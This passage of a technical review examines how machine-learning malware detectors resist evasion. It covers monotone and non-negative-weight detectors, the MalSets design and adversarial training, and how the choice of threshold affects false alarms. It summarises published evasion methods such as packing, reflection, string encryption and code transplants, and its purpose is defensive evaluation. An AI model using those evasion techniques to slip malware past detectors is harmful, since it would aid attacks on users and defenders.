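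Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues explain that when the attack edited real apps, it tried each proposed edit on a copy of the app and discarded any that caused errors in rebuilding it. This is much better evidence than an edited feature vector, though an app that builds correctly may still have lost its malicious function. A stricter test would run the altered malware to check its behavior, and remove unused permissions and dead code before classifying the app.

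The contest's main gap is that its attackers saw only the detectors' outputs. A convincing test needs a white-box attack on the complete defense, including any second model, with settings tuned to it. Testers should add search steps and starting points until the evasion rate stops rising. They should also report a result with no limit on changes, and report addition-only attacks separately from attacks that can remove features.

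A white-box attack alone isn't enough to measure robustness, because attacks differ in the edits they can make as well as in the information they use about the detector. Bostani and colleagues found that EvadeDroid usually beat PK-Greedy against neural networks trained with PGD on DREBIN features, although EvadeDroid had no access to the detector's parameters. If both attacks can make the same changes, such a result shows that the white-box search was weak, as it did for AME-AT in the 2019 contest.

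The fairest summary of several attacks is the share of malware for which at least one of them succeeds. Averaging their success rates makes a defense look stronger when some of the attacks are weak, and the highest single rate leaves out samples that evade detection only under another attack. At least one attack should also be new to the defender, but DeepTrust wasn't tested against such an attack.

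Testers should run the same attacks on an undefended model with the same features and false-positive rate. They should also train the models that support a paper's main claim several times with different seeds, to see whether a gain of five or ten points is larger than the variation between runs. Doing this for 1,000 models would be impractical, but repeating it for those few would not.

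## Detectors in which an added feature can never lower the score

Adversarial training searches for added features that help malware evade detection and trains on whatever it finds, so a better search may still find others that work. A monotone detector makes this search unnecessary because its malware score can never fall when a program gains a feature. An attacker who can only add features therefore can't get a lower score than the unaltered malware already has.

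### The proof

Write f(x) for the malware score of a feature vector x. The detector is monotone if f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ has a 1 everywhere that x does. The proof takes two lines:

1. Every vector x′ in S(x) has a 1 everywhere that x does, so f(x′) ≥ f(x).
2. If f(x) is above the threshold for malware, f(x′) is too, so the detector flags every vector in S(x).

Adding features never lowers a monotone detector's score, and the loss on malware falls as the score rises, so the highest loss over S(x) is the loss at x. Ordinary training on unaltered malware therefore minimizes the worst-case loss that adversarial training can only estimate. No addition-only attack can raise the evasion rate above the share of unaltered malware that the detector misses, whatever the attacker's budget or knowledge. That is why the white-box attacks in the 2019 contest got no extra malware past the two non-negative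 networks, NNNN and NNWC.

The five-feature detector from the first section becomes monotone if we set its three negative weights to 0. Malware with A and B then keeps its score of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 whatever the attacker adds. But a benign app with all five features, which used to score −0.5, now also scores 4, so no threshold can separate it from the malware.

### The benign programs it has to flag

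Any detector, monotone or not, that withstands every addition to a malware sample must also raise this false alarm on every benign program that has all of the sample's features.

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy two different designs lose in exchange for robustness. Their detectors used 3,514 yes-or-no features that record which objects a PDF file contains and where. One design was a monotone set of decision trees, and the other was a neural network with no restriction on its weights, trained with interval bounds. This method lets every feature that the attacker could switch on take any value from 0 to 1, calculates an upper limit on the resulting loss, and trains the network to lower that limit. Such a limit can prove that no insertion works, which a failed search for attacks cannot do.

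| Detector | False-positive rate | Malware proven safe from any insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% |
| Monotone trees (100 trees) | 1.78% | 99.0% |
| Network trained with interval bounds | 1.93% | 99.2% |

With 2,698 benign test files, these rates correspond to about 2, 48 and 52 false alarms. The two resistant designs raised almost the same number, which suggests that most of the extra false alarms come from requiring a detector to resist every insertion. Networks trained on PDFs with whole blocks of objects inserted or deleted kept their false-positive rates at 0.15% or less, but none of their detections were proven to withstand insertions. A gradient search limited to insertions got at least 15% of the malware past one of these networks.

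Monotone detectors can also catch some malware hidden inside benign files. When Chen and colleagues injected malicious code into benign PDFs, the ordinary network caught none of the 250 files and the monotone trees caught 48.8%. The trees probably missed the rest because the injection carried over only some of the original malware's features.

The conflict with benign programs affects less malware when the feature list is longer. In their 2021–2024 collection of Android apps, Herzog and colleagues found that it affects 32% of malware if the detector uses 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% with all strings. They don't explain how they counted, but they presumably mean malware whose features all occur together in at least one benign app. With a longer list, the malware is more likely to have a feature that the benign app lacks.

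These percentages don't measure how many benign apps a monotone detector would flag. A single large app can contain all the features of many small malware samples. The largest app in the collection has 36,265 strings, about 180 times as many as the median app.

### Monotone trees for Windows malware

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had examined between 2011 and 2014. Many of the roughly 200,000 features recorded what a program did when VirusTotal ran it, such as which files it opened, so the analysis wasn't purely static.

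The team first sorted the features by how easily an attacker could switch them on or off. It kept features that are easy to switch on but hard to switch off, such as imported functions. It reversed features that are easy to switch off but hard to switch on. For example, an attacker can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily obtain one, so the team set that feature to 1 when the signature was missing. It dropped features that are easy to switch both on and off, such as network addresses.

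Other features needed redesigning. An attacker who switches from one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) to another turns one feature off and another on, so the team merged all packers into a single feature. It also replaced counts with yes-or-no features such as "opened at least 32 files", which extra file operations can turn on but not off.

The team used the remaining 100,000 or so features to train boosted trees, a series of small decision trees whose outputs are added together. At each split, the training software required the branch for "feature present" to give at least as high a score as the branch for "feature absent". This makes each tree, and therefore their sum, monotone.

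To imitate real use, the team trained on scans from before a given date and tested on the next 40,000. Across five dates, ordinary trees with all the features detected 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone trees detected 61.9% at 1.0%. The gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the date.

Incer and colleagues call the average drop of about 13 points the cost of security. The drop has two causes, the monotone constraint and the loss of half the features. The team didn't train ordinary trees on the remaining features to separate the two effects. Discarding unreliable features may account for much of the drop.

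A compromise that loses less accuracy is to flag a program if either an ordinary or a monotone detector flags it. One such pair detected 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, which is nearly as good as the ordinary detector alone on unmodified programs. The monotone detector caught 56% of malware, about three-quarters of the pair's detections, and an attacker cannot hide those programs by adding features. An attacker could still hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary detector caught.

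Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in late 2018, when it added monotone models to its Defender antivirus to run alongside the ordinary ones. The company acknowledges that the monotone models detect less malware overall, but it reported that one of them was protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

Malware can carry a valid digital signature, as the LockerGoga ransomware did. Some attackers obtain signatures by posing as registered businesses. Incer's team partly guarded against this by trusting only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones. Microsoft's monotone models don't use signatures.

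### Neural networks without negative weights

A neural network with a single output for malware is monotone if none of its weights are negative. Adding a feature can then never lower a sum in the first layer. The usual activation function replaces negative sums with 0, so a larger sum never gives a smaller output, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The biases can have any sign because they don't depend on the input.

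The single output matters because in a network with separate malware and benign scores, as many have, an added feature could raise the benign score more than the malware score even without negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues cite a related proof in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, which shows that a non-negative network with competing outputs like these can be equivalent to an unrestricted one.

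In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko tested the constraint on the network and data of Grosse and colleagues. The attack got 96.7% of malware past the ordinary network and none past the non-negative one. Both networks missed 6.29% of unaltered malware, but the constraint raised the false-positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. Penalizing negative weights instead of forbidding them led to an evasion rate of 18.9%, more missed malware and more false positives. One possible reason is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one.

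Constraining only part of a network can also fail, because negative weights in an early layer can let added features lower the values that reach later layers. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that its two-part Windows malware detector fully resisted injected benign code only when both parts had non-negative weights.

The same paper notes that later studies evaded a non-negative version of MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, by appending bytes to the file. MalConv fills the unused end of its input with a special padding value. Appended bytes replace some of that padding instead of only adding to the input, which may be why the guarantee failed.

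### Whether every resistant detector is monotone

Herzog's team cites *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, as showing that monotonicity is both sufficient and necessary for resistance to additions. The proof of sufficiency is the two-line proof above, extended to any features whose values the attacker's changes can only raise.

Gimenez and colleagues proved that any robust detector can be rewritten as a function that converts its features into new ones, followed by a monotone function of the new features. The detector doesn't have to be monotone in the original features. Such a rewriting exists for every detector, robust or not, because the new feature can be the detector's own score. The rewriting guarantees robustness only if the attacker can't lower the new features.

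With yes-or-no features, a detector withstands every addition to every program it flags if and only if its final answer, "malware" or "benign", is monotone. The score may still fall, say from 4 to 2, as long as it stays above the threshold. If the detector only has to withstand additions to actual malware, it can give any answer on feature vectors that no malware has or can reach by adding features.

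The choice of features matters as much as the monotonicity constraint. Gimenez's team attacked 200 Windows malware samples per detector with eight black-box methods. On EMBER, a standard list of several thousand features, monotone boosted trees withstood the attacks on 73.5% of samples, and ordinary boosted trees on 75.0%. Monotonicity didn't help because an attacker can lower many EMBER features. For example, some record each byte's share of the file's text, which an attacker can reduce by adding text made of other bytes.

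The team then picked 40 features that an attacker would find hard to lower. The monotone trees withstood every attack, but so did an ordinary neural network, and ordinary trees withstood 99% of them. The monotone trees were also much worse at separating malware from benign files. Their AUC, the probability that a random malware sample scores higher than a random benign file, was 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees. The attacks were too weak to show how much robustness the monotone trees gained in return for the lower AUC.

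### How MalSets combines features

In an ordinary network, each unit in the first layer, which Herzog's team calls a channel, adds up the weights of all the features present. Suppose one channel gives the features A to E the weights 3, 2, −1, −1.5 and −2. Malware with only A and B produces a value of 5, and adding C, D and E lowers it to 0.5. The suspicious features A and B are still present, but the benign-looking features C, D and E cancel most of their effect.

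Herzog and colleagues observed this cancellation in the standard DREBIN network, their version of the one by Grosse and colleagues. A typical malware-indicating channel was active in 28% of apps before a white-box attack and 13% after it. For a typical benign-indicating channel, the share rose from 18% to 29%. The added features therefore hid some of the evidence of malware and outweighed the rest.

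Their detector, MalSets, works as follows:

1. A general-purpose text encoder converts each of the app's feature strings into a list of 3,072 numbers. It can do this for strings that never appeared in the training data.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values, one per channel, none of them negative. It processes each string separately.
3. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the largest value that any string produces.
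4. A final layer multiplies the 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up, with a bias, to get the malware score.

If F is the app's set of strings, o is the set of added strings and r_j is the value of channel j, then

r_j(F ∪ o) = max( r_j(F), r_j(o) ) ≥ r_j(F).

Additions therefore can't lower any channel, and the non-negative final layer turns this into a guarantee about the score.

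Taking each channel's maximum doesn't by itself stop added features from lowering the score, because a final weight can be negative. Suppose malware produces the values (3, 0.5) in two channels and the attacker's added strings produce (1, 2). The maxima are then (3, 2). With final weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of −1, the score falls from 1 to −2 and the malware evades detection. If we change the −2 to 0, the score is 2 before and after the attack.

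The small network in step 2 can have negative weights, unlike the layers of a fully non-negative network. It processes one string at a time, so an added string can't change the values for the strings already there. MalSets can therefore learn more complicated patterns in the text of each string without losing its guarantee.

### Results on Hypercube

The team tested MalSets on an extended version of Hypercube, a dataset that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) introduced to make tests of Android detectors more representative. The extended version has 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. About a tenth are labeled malware because at least two VirusTotal engines flagged them.

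Each detector was first trained on the apps from 2021. Every month from January 2022, it was also trained on the 400 apps it was least certain about, with their correct labels. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022. For most detectors, they are averages over five training runs.

The attacks added up to 100 code fragments to each malware sample, chosen from a collection of 33,280 taken from benign apps. At each step, the white-box attack, by Pierazzi and colleagues, picked the fragment that lowered the score most. Herzog's team used a record of which features each fragment adds, so it didn't have to rebuild the apps. The evasion rates cover only malware that the detector caught before the attack. F1 is in percent.

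| Detector | F1 without an attack | White-box evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DREBIN network | 37.5 | 100% |
| Same, only the output layer non-negative | 17.5 | 100% |
| Same, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% |
| MalSets without the non-negative final layer | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

Even an attacker who added fragments at random, without knowing anything about the detector, got 49.5% of the malware past the standard network. The 0% evasion rates of the monotone detectors follow from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the team built those detectors correctly, and the new information from the experiment is in the F1 scores.

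MalSets did about as well as the standard network, since a difference of 0.9 points is within the variation between training runs. But it scored almost 10 points lower than its unconstrained version, which lacks the guarantee. Two of the ordinary detectors in the comparison also had higher F1 scores than MalSets without an attack, and the better one reached 43.6.

All these F1 scores are low, partly because apps change over time. In the test months, 85% of the distinct strings had never appeared in the training year. On the older DREBIN data that Kouzemtchenko used, requiring a network's weights to be non-negative seemed to barely reduce performance, but here the same constraint reduced F1 by about two-thirds.

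Part of the large gap between MalSets and the fully non-negative network comes from MalSets' different training procedure, which gives malware more weight in the loss. When the team trained MalSets with the standard network's settings, its F1 in the validation months fell from 76.9 to 65.8. The non-negative network might have done better with MalSets' settings, but the team doesn't report that test.

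Taking the maximum explains only a small part of the gap. A version of MalSets that summed the channel values instead had an F1 of 36.3. It was just as resistant, because none of the values were negative.

The text encoder may not be essential either. A version without it, which gave each of 100,000 fixed strings its own position in the input, reached an F1 of 40.5, two points above MalSets. The main advantage of MalSets over that version was that its confidence scores better indicated which answers were wrong.

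### When attacked samples enter the monthly training

In another test, the white-box attacker altered malware every month from January 2022, and the altered samples replaced the originals in the pool from which each detector chose apps for analysts to label. Analysts could then label some of the evasive samples correctly, and the detector could learn from them.

Evasion fell only to 55.4% for the standard network, whose F1 was 17.4, and remained at 100% for the original linear DREBIN detector. It fell much more for other detectors, from 96.5% to 24.5% for the unconstrained version of MalSets and to 19.7% for a variant limited to 10,000 strings. The monotone detectors stayed at 0% evasion, with the same F1 as before, because the attacker found no addition that would help.

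In this test, the unconstrained version of MalSets had an F1 of 36.7, close to the 38.4 of MalSets, so monthly training on attacked samples had made up for most of the unconstrained version's lack of built-in resistance. MalSets had a clearer advantage against an attacker who kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was benign and therefore unlikely to select it for labeling. The unconstrained version's F1 then dropped to 30.3.

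The study includes no adversarially trained detector, meaning one trained with an inner maximizer. Some of its twelve comparison detectors have other defenses, such as limits on the size of each weight, and one is monotone. Monthly training on up to 400 labeled apps is a much weaker substitute for adversarial training.

The results therefore don't show whether MalSets offers a better balance than the adversarially trained networks from earlier sections. This gap matters because in the 2019 contest, the network trained with GRAMS flagged about half as many benign files as NNNN.

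## Whether attackers can also remove features

A monotone detector's guarantee and the allowed set S(x) both assume that every 1 in the malware's feature vector stays a 1. Malware has to keep using the functions it depends on, but a static extractor records only what it finds in the file, and a program can use a function without naming it where the extractor looks. Hiding a function this way changes its bit from 1 to 0, which has the same effect on the detector as removing the function, while the malware behaves as before.

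### How a feature disappears from view

On Windows, attackers usually hide features by packing the program. A packer compresses or encrypts a program's contents and adds a routine that restores them when the program starts. The packed file may list only the few imported functions that this routine needs. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) describes more elaborate packers that translate the program into code for a virtual machine or split its behavior into fragments. A program can also look up a function while running instead of importing it.

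Android apps can use reflection, which calls a method by a name supplied at run time, store encrypted strings, or load more code after starting. Many honest developers use these techniques too, for instance to protect their code from copying or make downloads smaller.

Some features are much harder to hide because Android enforces them. Malware that sends text messages, for example, has to request permission to do so in its manifest. Demontis and colleagues also consider intent filters hard to hide. An attacker can rename some app components, but must then change every reference to them in the code, and can't rename the components Android uses to start the app.

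Features in the code are easier to hide, particularly web addresses, which an app can encrypt. Hiding an API call is riskier, partly because the code added to hide it may look suspicious. Li and colleagues add that an attacker can't directly change DREBIN's "used permissions", because these depend on the app's requested permissions and API calls.

Demontis and colleagues selected 10,000 features, 6,990 from code and 3,010 from the manifest. Their stronger attacker could remove any code feature, so about 70% of the features were removable. This figure is generous to the attacker because it includes the used permissions and assumes that the malware still works after every removal.

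### DREBIN under a commercial obfuscator

Demontis and colleagues also tested obfuscation on real apps. They applied it in seven ways to about 1,500 malware samples, using DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects Android apps from reverse engineering. Four of the ways used a single technique (renaming, string encryption, reflection or class encryption), and the other three combined these techniques.

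At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection never fell below 90%. Most techniques left DREBIN's features largely intact. Renaming doesn't change the names of Android's own functions, and DexGuard's version of reflection leaves those names readable. String encryption mainly hides web addresses. Class encryption had the largest effect because it hides many API calls, but it doesn't change the manifest.

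This is good evidence that ordinary obfuscation doesn't defeat DREBIN, but it is weak evidence of how DREBIN would perform against an attacker who chooses what to hide. DexGuard wasn't designed to evade malware detectors, and it encrypts only part of an app. Some of the malware samples were also in the DREBIN collection, so the detectors may have trained on their original versions. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that a packer that loads all of an app's code at run time might evade static analysis completely.

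### When additions become less useful

The same team tested an ordinary linear detector and Sec-SVM, its own version with limited weights. In a white-box attack, two changes reduced the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. Sec-SVM's rate fell that far only after 15 changes. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so no single change could lower Sec-SVM's score by more than 0.5.

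The limits also affected which features the attacker changed most often. When the attacker could both add and remove features, the five most frequent changes were all additions against the ordinary detector and all removals against Sec-SVM. The most frequent change against Sec-SVM was removing a call that reads the name of the phone's network operator, which 46% of the malware contained.

Demontis and colleagues explain that their tuning gave Sec-SVM larger weights for malware features than for benign ones. Removing a malware feature therefore lowered the score more than adding a benign one. With a monotone detector, only removals can lower the score at all.

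But an attacker doesn't need to remove features to evade Sec-SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from benign apps into malware, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked 5,330 malware samples that an ordinary linear detector had caught and 4,108 that Sec-SVM had caught. Every altered app that their tools could build evaded the detector that had caught the original. This result excludes apps on which the tools failed, so the whole process would succeed less often.

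### From an evasive vector to a working program

Pierazzi and colleagues describe the relation between an edit and its effect on the features as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where z is the original program, T is the sequence of edits and φ is the feature extractor. The original feature vector is x, and δ is the change the attacker wants. The remaining term, η, contains the side-effect features, which change because the edited program has to remain valid and realistic. For example, transplanted code may need other functions and classes to work.

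They proved two results about when an evasive program exists:

- **Necessary condition:** some evasive vector must exist among the feature changes that the attacker's constraints allow.
- **Sufficient condition:** such a vector exists, and for every allowed feature change, the attacker knows a valid edit that produces exactly that change.

The necessary condition explains why a feature-space proof can protect against real programs. If no vector in the allowed set evades the detector, no program with a vector in that set can either. But the set has to include every vector the attacker's edits can produce. A proof over S(x) covers a transplant with dozens of side-effect features if they are all additions, but it doesn't cover an edit that hides even one feature.

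The attacker generally can't calculate side effects in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated them by inserting each piece of code into a minimal app and checking which features appeared. They avoided obfuscation because it might make the malware look more suspicious.

### Whether the malware still works

Li and colleagues used an attack that can both add and remove features to alter ten malware samples, then tested them in an Android emulator. Two of the samples didn't run before or after the changes. Of the other eight, three stopped working once altered. Ten samples are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

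Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* that this problem affects most earlier attacks on Android apps. Transplants often add so much code that the app fails to build or run. Many studies also checked only that the altered app installed and started, which doesn't show that its malicious behavior survived.

Their own attack adds and hides smaller components, including API calls and web addresses. To check that a modified app still works, they compare its execution logs and API calls with those of the original. The attack evaded four detectors at high rates and roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal. Because the attack both adds and hides components, these results don't show how much the hiding contributed.

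Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation outside the threat model for MalSets. They call both feasible, but they also describe removing malware features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Both statements can be true if "removing" a feature means that the program stops using it, rather than hiding it from the extractor. MalSets is vulnerable to hiding too, because a string that the extractor can't see contributes nothing to the score. The *DroidBreaker* results suggest that at least some hiding is already practical.

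### What removal does to each defense

In the monotone version of the five-feature detector, malware with A and B scores 4 whatever the attacker adds. Hiding A lowers the score to 1, and hiding B as well lowers it to −1, so the malware evades detection. The guarantee still holds for added features but doesn't cover hidden ones.

MalSets keeps only the largest value in each channel, so the effect of hiding a string depends on whether the app's other strings produce similar values there. If the top two strings in a channel produce 3 and 2.8, hiding the first lowers the channel by only 0.2. If the second produces 0.5, the channel drops by 2.5. Malware with several strong signs of malicious behavior may therefore still be detected after an attacker hides some of them, while malware with only one strong sign may escape detection if that sign is hidden.

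Adversarial training on S(x) has a similar weakness. The altered malware used in training always keeps its original features, so the detector can lower its worst-case loss by relying on them more heavily. This helps against additions but may make the detector more vulnerable to an attacker who removes those features. Depending on the model and training data, a network may still learn enough overlapping signs of malware to tolerate a few removals.

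### Widening the allowed set

A defender can respond by including selected removals in training. Let H be the set of features that the attacker can hide. The wider allowed set is

S_H(x) = { x′ in {0,1}^m : x′ has a 1 wherever x has a 1, except possibly at features in H }.

For malware at [1,1,0], S(x) contains [1,1,0] and [1,1,1]. If the attacker can hide the first feature, S_H(x) contains those two points plus [0,1,0] and [0,1,1]. Each hideable feature that the malware has doubles the size of the set.

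The wider set also includes more benign programs. A detector that resists every change in S_H(x) has to flag any benign program that has all the malware's features outside H, even if it has none of the features in H. If the attacker can hide all of the malware's features, S_H(x) contains every possible vector, so the detector has to flag every program.

For a monotone detector, the worst vector in S_H(x) is the one in which the attacker hides every feature in H that the malware has and adds nothing, so a trainer could compute the worst-case loss exactly. But the features in H would then appear only in benign programs during training. They would not help identify malware, and the detector would in effect learn to ignore them. Incer and colleagues did something similar by hand when they discarded Windows features that attackers could easily switch both on and off.

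Ignoring features that attackers can hide can make a detector miss more malware. Demontis and colleagues trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, which their attacker couldn't remove. It did significantly worse than the full version on unaltered malware.

Li and colleagues kept the code features and trained a neural network against both additions and removals. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.32% to 1.78%, which is an increase from about 27 false alarms to about 150 among some 8,500 benign test apps. The share of unaltered malware it missed fell slightly, from 3.7% to 3.2%. They didn't train a comparable network against additions alone, so it's unclear whether training against removals caused the extra false alarms.

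Li and colleagues' white-box tests also allow a rough comparison of attacks with and without removals. They note that PGD ℓ1 becomes BCA if it can only add features. The table gives evasion rates for 800 malware samples, including any that the detectors missed without an attack.

| Detector | BCA, additions only | PGD ℓ1, additions and removals |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38.9% | 30.5% |
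| Adversarial training with autoencoder | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Five such networks | 8.3% | 11.5% |

PGD ℓ1 could have made the same changes as BCA, so it must have missed evasive vectors against the adversarially trained network. Removals may have helped against the group of five, but the difference is small. These detectors had also been trained against removals, and a detector trained only against additions might do much worse.

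### Hiding as evidence of malware

Hiding features often leaves traces that a detector can use. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* examined 119 static features for signs of packing. Similarly, a detector may be able to tell that an Android app uses reflection or loads code at run time.

Such traces can partly make up for the lost features. Suppose the monotone five-feature detector had a sixth feature for reflection, with a weight of 2. Hiding A through reflection would then lower the score from 4 to 3 instead of to 1. But the extractor must be able to detect the trace. DexGuard's decryption routines, for example, aren't part of the Android API, so DREBIN doesn't record them as suspicious calls.

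Packing doesn't necessarily defeat static detectors that use more than a list of imports. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) explains that common packers leave parts of a Windows file untouched, which limits their effect on a learned detector. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) cites a large study in which detectors could distinguish packed malware from packed benign programs, but only if the packers weren't too new and were properly represented in the training data.

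A detector that uses only imported functions has less information about a file. Even a packed Windows file needs a readable header to run, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues used API calls as features and left out the header's contents. Results for packed files from detectors with richer features therefore don't show that their networks would cope with packing.

Treating packing as evidence of malware can also cause false alarms. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) warns that malware in training sets is packed far more often than benign software, so a detector may learn to recognize packing instead of malicious behavior. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) tests for this by packing both benign and malicious files with the same tool and scanning them again. A detector that equates packing with malware would flag both. A high detection rate on packed malware is therefore reassuring only if the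 detector still accepts packed benign programs.

### Running the program

A defender can also run a suspicious program in an isolated environment and record what it does. The program has to unpack any packed code before running it and decrypt any encrypted address before contacting it. Demontis and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for apps that load code at run time.

Running every file to observe its behavior takes too many resources for most detection engines, according to *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection*, and some packers also make that behavior harder to observe. An engine could use fewer resources by running only programs whose files show signs of hiding something. Detecting malware without those signs would still depend on the static detector.

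Features recorded at run time don't remove the need for robust training either. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) points out that a detector trained on them may still rely on only a few features, which an attacker could then target.

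## What robust training costs in accuracy and false alarms

Most files that a detector scans are benign, and nobody has altered them to fool it. Robust training can change how the detector classifies these files too. The change often doesn't show up in accuracy, the share of all test programs classified correctly, because detecting more malware can offset the extra false alarms.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

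Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested their six Windows networks on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign files without any attack:

| Trained with | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| dFGSM | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| rFGSM | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| BGA | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| BCA | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Grosse attack | 90.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

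All six accuracies lie within 1.3 points of each other, but the rates of false positives and missed malware differ widely. Compared with ordinary training, rFGSM training lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and the share of malware missed by 2.4 points, but raised the false positive rate by 3.6 points. Training with the Grosse attack lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and the false positive rate by 3.9 points, but raised the share of malware missed by 5.9 points. The changes for BGA and BCA are small enough to be due to chance.

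The team attributes the extra false alarms to the altered malware used in training. Adding features to malware can make it look more like benign programs, so a network that learns to flag the altered malware will also flag some benign programs. The same training makes the network more confident about regions where the original data had relatively little malware, so it misses fewer malware samples.

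The Grosse attack is designed to raise the network's benign output, without regard to its malware output. The team argues that the network therefore does not necessarily have low confidence in the malware label for the resulting vectors, and that this lowers false positives but increases missed malware.

This second explanation is doubtful. The two outputs are logarithms of probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one always lowers the other. And if the altered vectors were just easier to classify, the network should have ended up close to the undefended one, but its rate of missed malware was 5.9 points higher. The two training methods may have produced networks that balance missed malware and false alarms differently.

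### A million files

Half of the test files were malware, which is far more than most detectors encounter. Suppose instead that a detector scans a million files and 1% of them are malware, so there are 10,000 malicious and 990,000 benign files. If the error rates stay the same, three of the networks would do as follows:

| Trained with | Malware caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Accuracy |
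|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 9,190 | 81,180 | 10.2% | 91.8% |
| rFGSM | 9,430 | 116,820 | 7.5% | 88.3% |
| Grosse attack | 8,600 | 42,570 | 16.8% | 95.6% |

rFGSM training catches 240 more malware files and raises 35,640 more false alarms, or almost 150 for each extra catch. The order of the accuracies also changes. The network trained with the Grosse attack had the lowest accuracy on the balanced test set, but here it has the highest. Accuracy isn't a good guide here either, since a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99%.

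These figures assume that nobody has altered the malware. If every attacker used the Grosse attack, the undefended network would catch only about 30 of the 10,000 malicious files, and the rFGSM-trained network would catch about 6,500. Robust training would then catch 6,470 more malicious files with the same 35,640 false alarms, or one more for every five or six false alarms. If attackers altered a tenth of the malware, there would be about 41 false alarms per extra catch. Whether robust training is worth the false alarms therefore depends heavily on how common evasion is.

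All of these networks would raise too many false alarms to be practical. A detector that catches 90% of malware would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be right.

### Comparing detectors at one false-positive rate

The detectors in the 2018 study flagged a file if "malware" was the more probable label, but a defender can choose a different threshold without retraining.

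The published rates are not enough to determine whether rFGSM training made the network better or worse at separating unaltered malware from benign files. The rFGSM-trained network flags 11.8% of benign files. If the undefended network's threshold were lowered until it flagged the same share, it would miss less than 8.1% of unaltered malware, but the exact figure is unknown. If it missed 5%, the training would have made the network worse, whereas if it missed 7%, the training would have made it better.

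The threshold affects evasion rates too, because the lower it is, the further an attacker has to reduce the malware probability. Differences in threshold probably can't explain the fall from 99.7% to 35.0% under the Grosse attack, but they could explain many of the smaller differences between defenses.

For a fairer comparison, the tester sets each detector's threshold on benign programs kept out of training, so that all detectors have the same false-positive rate. The tester then measures how much unaltered malware each one catches and attacks each one at that threshold. The 2018 study and most later ones didn't do this, so we don't know how their networks would rank at a false-positive rate of 1%, or how much of their resistance to attack would remain.

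*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* points out that evasion rates can be misleading even when detectors are compared at the same false-positive rate. Many evasion rates count only malware that the detector caught before the attack, and this set differs between detectors. A detector that catches only the most obvious malware may look robust because those samples are hard to disguise. The study therefore attacks only samples that every detector catches. This makes the comparison fairer, but the detector that catches the least malware largely determines the set, so much of the malware that is harder to detect is left out.

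Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires a large benign test set. With 3,800 benign files, a 1% rate means 38 false alarms, and a 0.1% rate means about four, too few for a precise estimate.

### Results near a false-positive rate of 1%

DeepTrust, which won the 2025 Android contest, flagged 49 of 5,000 benign apps, one fewer than the contest's 1% limit allowed. While developing it, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested simpler networks without enforcing the limit. The table compares three of these with the weaker of DeepTrust's two networks. The evasion rates cover all malware.

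| Network | False-positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.4% | 24.6% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial training, up to 75 changes | 1.1% | 18.6% | 68.6% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial training, up to 100 changes | 1.6% | 15.8% | 62.3% | 90.4% |
| DeepTrust's weaker network, up to 75 changes | 0.4% | 24.5% | 83.0% | 95.7% |

In the first three rows, evasion after 25 changes falls as the false-positive rate rises. If 1% of samples were malware, the share of correct alarms would drop from 67% for the ordinary network to 35% for the network trained with up to 100 changes.

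The last row suggests that part of the improvement comes from flagging more apps. DeepTrust's weaker network used the same adversarial training settings as the network in the second row, but its false-positive and evasion rates were close to those of the ordinary network. It also differed from the second-row network in shape and in its other training settings, which could also explain the result. Testing all four detectors at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training.

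The full DeepTrust system did better within the 1% limit on false positives, with an evasion rate of 56.7% after 25 changes. Some robustness is therefore possible at that limit, although the result also depends on combining several models.

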